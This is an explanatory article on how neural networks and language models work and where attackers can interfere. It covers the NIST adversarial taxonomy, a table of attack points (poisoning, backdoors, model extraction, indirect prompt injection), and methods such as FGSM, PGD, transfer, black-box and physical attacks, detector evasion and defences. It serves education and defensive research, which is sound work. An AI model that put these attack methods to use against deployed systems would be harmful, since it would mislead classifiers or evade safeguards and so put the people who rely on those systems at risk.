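# The layers of a neural network and the points where attackers can interfere

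## How a layered network works and where it can be reached

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The first list, called the input layer, might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the vectors that represent pieces of text. One or more hidden layers then compute new numbers from the layer before them, and an output layer turns the last hidden layer's numbers into a score for each possible answer. Engineers choose the network's structure but do not write its rules. A training procedure uses a large set of examples to find the weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly each number in one layer affects those in the next.

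Layered neural networks sort medical scans, filter spam, guide vehicles and, as large language models, write text and operate other software. Attackers may try to make them fail, copy them, or recover private records from them. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. It covers bad inputs as well as attacks on the training data, the file that holds the weights, the memory of the machine that runs the model, and the software that connects the model to its users. Even a network small enough to compute by hand has most of these weak points.

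### A network with two hidden units

The basic part is the unit, or neuron. In *Hacking Neural Networks*, a tutorial for security practitioners, Kissner (2019) describes it as a short function that multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so ReLU(−0.5) is 0 and ReLU(0.5) is 0.5.

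Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and must choose between two answers, A and B. All its biases are zero, to keep the sums short. The hidden layer has two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(0.5·x1 + x2)

The output layer computes one score for each answer:

zA = 2·h1 + h2
zB = −h1 + 2·h2

The eight coefficients in these four lines (1, −1, 0.5, 1, 2, 1, −1, 2) are the weights. For the input x = (1.0, 0.5), the first hidden unit gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. These two values are the hidden state. The scores are then zA = 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 and zB = −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5.

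Raw scores like these are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. e to the power 2.0 is 7.39 and e to the power 1.5 is 4.48, so A gets 7.39 / 11.87 = 0.62 and B gets 0.38. The whole calculation, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass. Swapping the two inputs to (0.5, 1.0) makes the first hidden unit's sum negative, so ReLU sets it to zero. The scores become 1.25 and 2.5, and the probability of A falls to 0.22.

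Without ReLU the hidden layer would add nothing. Substituting the first pair of equations into the second would give zA = 2.5·x1 − x2 and zB = 3·x2, which is a single layer. With ReLU those formulas hold only where both hidden sums are positive, and different ones apply elsewhere, so the network's output can bend. Kissner uses this to build a "hat" by hand from three ReLU units. A hat is a function that rises to a peak at one chosen value and is zero almost everywhere else, and enough hats of different heights, side by side, can approximate any curve. Trained networks rarely contain such tidy structures, but the functions that ReLU networks compute are still made of straight pieces.

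In the same example, someone can change the answer without touching the input. Reversing the sign of a single weight, the 2 that links h1 to A, lowers the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.18. Leaving the weights alone but forcing h1 to zero during the computation lowers it from 0.62 to 0.27. Someone who can see only the output probabilities, 0.62 and 0.38, can still work out the gap between the two scores, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, about 0.5. Collecting these gaps for many well-chosen inputs begins to reveal the weights.

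### How training sets the weights

Training adjusts weights that start out more or less random. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer in a training example. Kissner uses the squared difference between the two. Classifiers more often use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the correct answer, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. If the correct answer for x = (1.0, 0.5) is A, the loss of the small network is −ln 0.62, or 0.47.

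The next step is to find out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the update rule, gradient descent, moves every weight a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

Backpropagation finds the slopes by starting at the output and working back. With softmax and the logarithmic loss, the error at each score is the probability minus the target, which gives 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 for A and 0.38 − 0 = 0.38 for B. The slope for an output weight is that error times the hidden value the weight multiplies. For the weight from h1 to A, this is −0.38 × 0.5 = −0.19. The minus sign means a larger weight gives a smaller loss, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises from 2 to 2.019. Backpropagation then passes the errors back through the output weights to h1 and h2, and from there to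 the four first-layer weights that feed them. Updating all eight weights once in this way raises the probability of A from 0.62 to 0.74.

Real training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples, usually averaging the loss over a batch before each step. Kissner points out that the descent may settle in a valley that is not the lowest. A more important limitation for security is that the arithmetic is the same whether a label is correct or false. If someone had labelled the same example B, a single step would have lowered the probability of A to 0.39 and reversed the network's answer. One bad example has far less effect in a network with billions of weights and a huge training set, and only experiments can show how many it takes.

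Anyone who has the weights can also carry the chain of slopes one step further back, from the first layer's weights to the inputs. This gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input, which shows which way to nudge each pixel to make the answer worse.

### From three layers to a language model

A language model has the same three kinds of layer, with extra components at both ends. It predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

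First, a tokeniser, which is ordinary software, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. An embedding table then swaps each number for a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that researchers often use in experiments, the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens and each vector is 4,096 numbers long. These vectors are the input layer. The text itself never enters the network, which makes text more awkward to attack than images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can change a token only by replacing it with another.

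The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, 32 of them in this model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stack as a running sum. If r(i) is the hidden state after block i, then

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(0) is the embedding, a(i) is what the block's attention part adds and m(i) is what its MLP adds. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a plain layered network.) Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each token has its own, and the blocks keep adding to it.

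Attention moves information between tokens. The block computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token's hidden state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the products. Softmax turns these sums into weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. For example, the verb after "The secretaries near the car" should be "have", not "has", and attention can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position where the model chooses the verb.

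The MLP works on one token at a time and closely resembles the small network above. It has a matrix of weights, then a nonlinear function, then a second matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP in each block has 14,336 hidden units. Researchers call these units the "neurons" of a language model.

A model writes one token at a time, and to compute each new token, attention needs the keys and values of all the previous ones. Because no token attends to later ones, these keys and values never change once computed, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token. It is a numerical record of the conversation so far, stored in the memory of a machine that often serves many customers at once.

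After the last block, the model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by the output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is 128,256 logits. They are all computed from the same 4,096 numbers, so they contain much less independent information than their count suggests. This later helped people who wanted to recover the output matrix from outside the model.

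The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, uses softmax to turn the results into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. With the small network's two logits, 2.0 and 1.5, A's probability is 0.62 at a temperature of 1, 0.73 at 0.5, and 0.56 at 2. The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole procedure.

### What the hidden units stand for

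Nobody decides in advance what a hidden unit should respond to. If single units correspond to recognisable concepts, someone with access to the hidden states could find the few units behind a behaviour and watch or change them.

For some years most researchers thought that individual neurons do not represent single concepts. Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The favoured explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. On that view, researchers must untangle the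 hidden state before they can interpret it, so they trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to rewrite it as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Several groups have since returned to studying individual neurons. Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They ranked its units by their influence on the gap between the logits of the singular and plural verbs, kept the highest-ranking ones, set the rest to their average values, and checked whether the gap remained. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which made the circuit roughly as small as those found with sparse autoencoders. The circuits were about a hundred times smaller when they measured the MLP before its second matrix instead of after it.

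In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim. It treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also revisits the image model behind the cat-and-car example and attributes its hard-to-interpret neurons to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

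Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish a passage in which the neuron would fire from a random one with 95% accuracy. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

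Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), studied neurons' effects on the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can be true even if the neuron fires on unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. A good part of the disagreement between 2023 and 2026 seems to come from whether neurons are judged by their inputs or their outputs.

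*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), disputes the word "clean". It applied Goodfire's 2.9% loss budget to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the count per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply does not test the claim that 90% of poles have one job, but it does show that even where individual units are legible, the computation as a whole may not be. The safest reading of the evidence at the end of 2026 is probably that most neurons are more orderly than researchers used to believe, but a great many of them are at work on every token.

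*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on context. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Adding the neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. These techniques work equally well for defenders and attackers who have the model's weights.

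### Stages, goals and access

Different people can reach a model at different times in its life, which has roughly four stages. In the data stage, developers collect and label examples. In training, they compute the weights. In inference, the finished model runs. The interface is the software through which users, documents and tools exchange data with the model.

Other papers divide the sequence differently. *Landseer* (2026), a study of defences, divides it into data processing, training, testing and deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists eight stages, including one for retrieval and memory, one for prompting and one for tool use. The extra detail is useful because "poisoning", for example, can refer to tampering with the original training data, the examples that teach a model to refuse, a company's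 document store or the description of a tool, and each requires a different defence.

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has the most finely divided scheme, with 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. It draws a boundary wherever there is a material change in who can reach the system, what they can reach or how they get to it. For example, developers often train a language model first on sample answers and then on human rankings of its answers. Many frameworks treat this as one stage, but the paper separates the two because the people who write the sample answers and the people who rank the model's answers can each corrupt a different part of the training. Feedback from users of a running model also often becomes training data for the next one, so an attack at the end of the sequence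 can re-enter at the beginning.

The distribution layer covers the stage between training and inference, which a simple two-part division leaves out. At this stage a model is a file or set of files that people upload, download and load onto their own machines. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) deals with malicious files that can compromise the user's computer when the user loads the model, runs it or trains it further. For rented models, *From Models to Services* (2026) treats the provider that runs the model and other customers on the same hardware as possible attackers. Most earlier work had concentrated on the model and the people who query it.

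*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025, is the standard reference for attackers' goals and powers. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Three attacker goals apply to both. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system, for example through inputs that make it use far more computing time than usual. An integrity violation makes the system perform against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, which for NIST includes both the training data and the model's own weights and design, although in traditional security a leak of the weights or design would count as a breach of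 confidentiality.

The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI. The attacker is often the user, who wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the system, for example to obtain an answer the model would normally refuse to give. The harm then typically falls on a third party.

NIST also lists what an attacker may be able to control. For predictive AI there are six entries:

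- training data control, the power to insert or change some of the training examples;
- model control, the power to change the weights, including by sending harmful updates in federated learning, where many participants train one model together;
- testing data control, the power to alter the inputs of the finished model;
- label limit, which is really a restriction: the attacker can alter examples but not their labels;
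- source code control, the power to change the training program or a library it uses;
- query access, the power to send inputs and receive predictions.

The list for generative AI has four attacker capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access carry over from the earlier list. The new one is resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will take in while it runs. Resource control is dangerous because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved web page all become tokens in one sequence.

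An attack may need more than one of these powers. A backdoor typically needs two, because the attacker must plant the pattern in the training data and later put the same pattern into an input. Query access also varies by service. A service that returns only the answer "A" reveals less than one that returns the probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, and some services let the customer adjust the temperature or add a bias to chosen logits.

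An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the system fully, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the ordinary interface. Gray-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box experiments mainly as a test of the worst case. That worst case is now ordinary for models whose developers publish the weights, because anyone who downloads such a model has white-box access to it and can compute gradients. Downloading the model doesn't let them alter the weights of the copy that a company runs on its own servers.

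The taxonomy deliberately covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. A file that runs hidden code when loaded, or an electrical fault in a memory chip, is therefore mostly outside its scope, even though either can leave a network with the wrong weights. The table below includes both kinds of attack because they can affect the same parts of a network.

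| Part of the network | Stage at which it is exposed | Access the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Inference | Control of the input, with either the weights (white-box) or repeated queries (black-box) | An adversarial example: a slightly altered photograph that gets the wrong label |
| Output layer | Inference | Queries; probabilities or logits reveal more than bare answers | Model extraction, which recovers weights or abilities from the replies |
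| Training data | Data | The power to add or change some of the examples | A backdoor that stays silent until its trigger appears in an input |
| Weights while training runs | Training | Control of the training code, or a place among the participants in joint training | Harmful updates from one participant in federated learning |
| Stored weights | Between training and inference | Write access to the checkpoint, or a victim who downloads the attacker's file | A model file that runs hidden code when a user loads it |
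| Tokeniser | Between training and inference | Write access to the tokeniser's files | An altered tokeniser that splits dangerous strings in a different way |
| Weights in memory | Inference | Usually a program on the same hardware | A flipped bit that changes one weight |
| Hidden states and key-value cache | Inference | Control of the machine, or a shared service that leaks | Recovery of another customer's text through a shared cache |
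| Software around the model | Interface | Control of a document, web page or tool result that enters the model's context | Indirect prompt injection |

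## Changing the input: adversarial examples from 2013

Spammers were attacking trained classifiers years before anyone attacked deep networks. A typical spam filter of the early 2000s learned a weight for each word and added up the weights of the words in a message, so spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) analysed this as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest change that gets a message through and the filter's designer tries to anticipate it. Anyone who opened such a message could see the tampering, but in 2013 researchers discovered that an altered image can change a network's answer and still look the same to a person.

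### The 2013 discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a deep network can classify an image correctly and still misclassify a very similar one. Computer vision researchers had generally assumed that this would not happen. The assumption seemed safe because a change too small to see does not turn a picture of a bus into a picture of something else.

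"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while every pixel stayed between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Finding the exact smallest change is too hard for a deep network, so the researchers used a standard optimisation program to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. One network was AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", and the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

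Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers from perfect to zero on its training images. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors.

The researchers also split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Test images altered to fool the first network raised the second network's error rate from about 2% to only 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged the same alterations to 0.1 per pixel, the second network got 43% of the images wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks had no training images in common, so the weakness could not be just an accident of one training run.

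### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but spread densely among normal images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add the results.

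This led them to a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss for input x with correct answer y and weights θ, and ∇x J is the list of its slopes with respect to each value in x. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every value therefore moves by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss, and a single backward pass gives all the directions.

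In the small network with two inputs and two hidden units, the margin between the scores is zA − zB = 2.5·x1 − 4·x2 when both hidden units are active. At x = (1.0, 0.5) the margin is 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5, so the answer is A. To increase the loss, an attacker lowers x1 and raises x2. Changing each by ε = 0.1 gives the input (0.9, 0.6) and a margin of 2.25 − 2.4 = −0.15, so the answer becomes B. The margin falls by 0.1 × (2.5 + 4) = 0.65 because both changes lower it.

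If a sum has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, an attack that changes each input by at most ε can move the sum by ε·m·n, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, a sum with two inputs moves by 0.00014. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the sum moves by about 10.5, which would exceed most margins. Random noise of the same size raises and lowers the sum about equally often, so its effect grows only with the square root of n and would typically be about 0.03. The argument is incomplete, because a larger image may also give the network more evidence for the right answer and hence a larger margin, but it does explain why directed changes are so much more harmful than noise.

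Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, a network of "maxout" units (which output the largest of several weighted sums) got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A classifier with no hidden layer got 99.9% wrong, which is evidence against depth or complexity as the cause. Networks built from units that respond only near one stored pattern still made many errors, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. Such networks are hard to train for demanding tasks, and Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks are easy to train and easy to attack for the same reason.

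*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often the straight line from an image to its FGSM version crosses from one linear piece of the network's function into another. It found many such crossings, more than on a line in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption, as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, that deep networks are linear around an image, but the attack only requires most slopes to keep their sign along the line.

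### How a disturbance moves through the layers

The small network also shows how a change grows on its way to the output. Moving the input from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6) lowers the first hidden unit from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the second from 1.0 to 1.05. Score zA falls from 2.0 to 1.65, and zB rises from 1.5 to 1.8. The straight-line distance between the old and new values is 0.14 at the input, 0.21 in the hidden layer and 0.46 at the output.

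Each layer can stretch a change by at most a certain factor, which depends on its weights. The factors for the two layers here are 1.5 and 2.24, and ReLU never adds to the stretch, so a change can grow by at most 1.5 × 2.24 ≈ 3.35 times in total. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such limits for AlexNet's eight layers and got values from 2.75 to 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000. Small limits rule out adversarial examples, and work on provable defences starts from this fact. Large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, because one layer may strongly stretch a change that the next layer greatly shrinks.

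### Attacking in many steps

FGSM computes the slopes at the starting point and makes a single jump. If the slopes change on the way, the jump can fail to cause a misclassification. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites ImageNet error rates of 63 to 69% for FGSM with values of ε that varied by a factor of sixteen, so a bigger jump added little to the error rate.

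Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x(t), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls any input that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the small network's margin goes from 0.5 to 0.24 and then to −0.02. The third step would move each input by 0.12 in total, so the projection cuts it back to 0.1 and the margin ends at −0.15. FGSM reached the same point in one jump because nothing bends in this region.

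An attack of this kind could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became the standard test for a defence.

### Attacking without the weights

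PGD requires the network's weights. An attacker who lacks them can build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that two models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one set also lines up with the other. When their maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

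The attacker can also train the substitute to imitate its target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues sent images to a commercial classification service, trained their own network on the labels it returned, and used that network's gradients to create adversarial images. The service misclassified 84% of them.

An attacker who can query the model directly does not need a substitute. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) separates score-based attacks, which use the probability of each answer, from decision-based attacks, which use only the answer. With probabilities, an attacker can estimate slopes by trial. In the small network, raising x1 by 0.01 moves the margin from 0.5 to 0.525, so the slope is 2.5. Testing every value in a large photograph this way would take 150,528 queries, so practical attacks use fewer.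 The Square attack, for example, changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it helps. An attacker who gets only the answers can start from an image that already has the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, staying just on the wrong side of the boundary.

Attacks that use only a network's output scores can be nearly as damaging as attacks that use its gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports tests of face classifiers with changes of up to 0.031 to each input value. One undefended network's accuracy fell from 95.8% on unaltered faces to 0.2% under Square, a score-based attack, and 0% under gradient-based attacks. With MID, a defence meant to protect the privacy of training data, the same architecture had 88.8% accuracy under Square but only 0.9% under a form of the gradient-based attack PGD,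 so testing it with queries alone would have made it seem robust.

### Printed patterns and altered road signs

A physical attack has to work on camera images taken at different distances, from different angles and in different lighting. Fine detail gets lost in these images, so physical patterns tend to be coarse and visible. To handle the variation, attackers optimise one pattern over many photographs of the object under different conditions. Printed patches are more general, since an attacker can place the same patch in many different scenes without altering anything else.

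Eykholt and colleagues ran the best-known road-sign test in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed-limit sign. This worked in 100% of the photographs taken under laboratory conditions and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and gave it only the cropped image of the sign from each frame. The results therefore show that the stickers can work from different viewpoints, but they don't measure how likely a complete driving system would be to fail to stop.

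Kotyan describes other demonstrations, including specially patterned glasses used to attack face recognition and a few small stickers on the ground at a junction that caused a self-driving car to move into the opposite lane. Lane detection and sign classification are different parts of the system, and success in attacking one is little evidence that an attack on the other would work.

### Inputs that waste computation

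Energy-latency attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as availability violations, slow a network down instead of changing its answer. They work because the time and energy a model uses can depend on its input. A language model does more computation when a request draws out a very long reply, or when it contains unusual strings of characters, which can split into many more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. On such a chip, the small network would use less energy on (0.5, 1.0), where one hidden unit is zero, than on (1.0, 0.5), where both are active.

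Shumailov and colleagues (2021) gave the name "sponge examples" to inputs designed to increase a model's energy use and delay. They searched for them both with gradients and by repeatedly mutating and selecting inputs. Language models were much more vulnerable than image models, and their energy use and delay often rose by a factor of about 30. The team's attack on Microsoft's online translator raised its response time from one millisecond to six seconds. Limits on input length, output length and total computing time cap the damage but also block some legitimate requests.

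### Training on attacked inputs

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. For the small network, this would mean training on (0.9, 0.6) with the label A.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on equal parts normal and FGSM images, which cut its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise left the rate near 90%. Averaging the answers of twelve networks didn't help much either: the error rate was 91.1% when the attack was designed against all twelve.

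Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on each training example, and the outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and get the loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the network on those examples. In practice PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low loss is strong evidence of this but not proof.

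They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 out of 255. The network trained against PGD classified 87.3% of normal images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial images made using an independently trained copy of the robust network, and 86.0% on those made using a normally trained copy. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

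Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which brought PGD training to ImageNet using 53 machines, estimates that this multiplies the normal training time by roughly the number of attack steps. Training with a one-step attack avoids most of the extra computation, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attack. This is slightly better than the strongest earlier fast method, though a multi-step method using several times as much computation still did better.

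### Defences that only hid the gradient

Other defences seemed to offer robustness with less computation. Many altered the input or the network in ways that made gradients useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place.

Suppose a defender of the small network rounds each input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to an input now usually has no effect on the output, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere and FGSM has no direction to follow. But the input (0.9, 0.6) still gives B, and an attacker can find it by running the network with the rounding and calculating the slopes as if there were no rounding.

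*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the causes into three kinds. A defence may shatter gradients, as rounding does. It may randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient differs on every run. Or it may pass the data through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The 2018 paper developed attacks that counter the first kind by replacing the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth substitute, the second by averaging over many random runs, and the third with a reformulation that avoids the long chain of computations.

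A defence is suspect if it withstands white-box attacks but fails against black-box ones, a warning sign described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). An attacker who has the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so the white-box attack must have searched in the wrong direction. Researchers came to use a list of five such signs as a test, treating a defence that showed none as sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned that a defence can pass the whole list and still owe its apparent strength to hidden gradients, especially if it injects random noise. The better test is an adaptive attack, designed against that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works.

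### Proofs of robustness

A certified defence proves that no change below a given size can alter the answer, whichever attack produces the change. If neither input to the small network moves by more than ε from (1.0, 0.5), both hidden units stay active over the relevant range and the margin is at least 0.5 − 6.5·ε. The answer therefore remains A for any ε below about 0.077.

Deep networks have too many units for such a direct calculation, so researchers use bounds that are easier to compute but looser. The simplest bound is the product of every layer's maximum stretch. For AlexNet, this product is 790,000, so the guarantee would cover only changes too small to be of interest.

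Randomised smoothing gets around this by ignoring the network's internals. It classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if noise of standard deviation σ yields one answer with probability p > ½, no change to the input shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the returned answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.64.

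On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, a change of that length is about a third of one brightness level per value. An attack that moves every value by 4 levels, a common test on ImageNet, has a length of about 6. Certified guarantees cover much smaller changes than the attacks researchers usually test. Smoothing also requires running the network thousands of times to certify one image.

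### Watching the hidden layers

Adversarial inputs often produce unusual hidden states, so one possible defense is to leave the network unchanged and add a detector. Some detectors are small classifiers attached to a hidden layer. Others compare an input's hidden state with those of normal training images and reject the input if the distance is too large.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), including several of this type, and evaded all of them. They added the detector's score to the loss, so that the attack searched for an input that would fool both the classifier and the detector. This works because a detector made of differentiable layers is also a neural network and has adversarial examples too. Detection may still catch attackers who do not know about it or who cannot risk many failed attempts.

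Changing the hidden values on top of adversarial training has given better results. *MeanSparse* (2024) computes the average of each hidden feature over the training set and, before each activation function, suppresses small variations around that average. Attackers can no longer exploit those variations, but larger, more informative ones still pass through. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adjusts activations differently. It raised one CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy over several attacks by 4.99 percentage points, with a modest loss of accuracy on normal images. Defences like these particularly need adaptive testing because blocking small variations also flattens gradients.

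### The best results by 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset. "Allowed change" is the most that an attack may change any one colour value.

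| Dataset | Allowed change | Accuracy under attack | Same model, normal images | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

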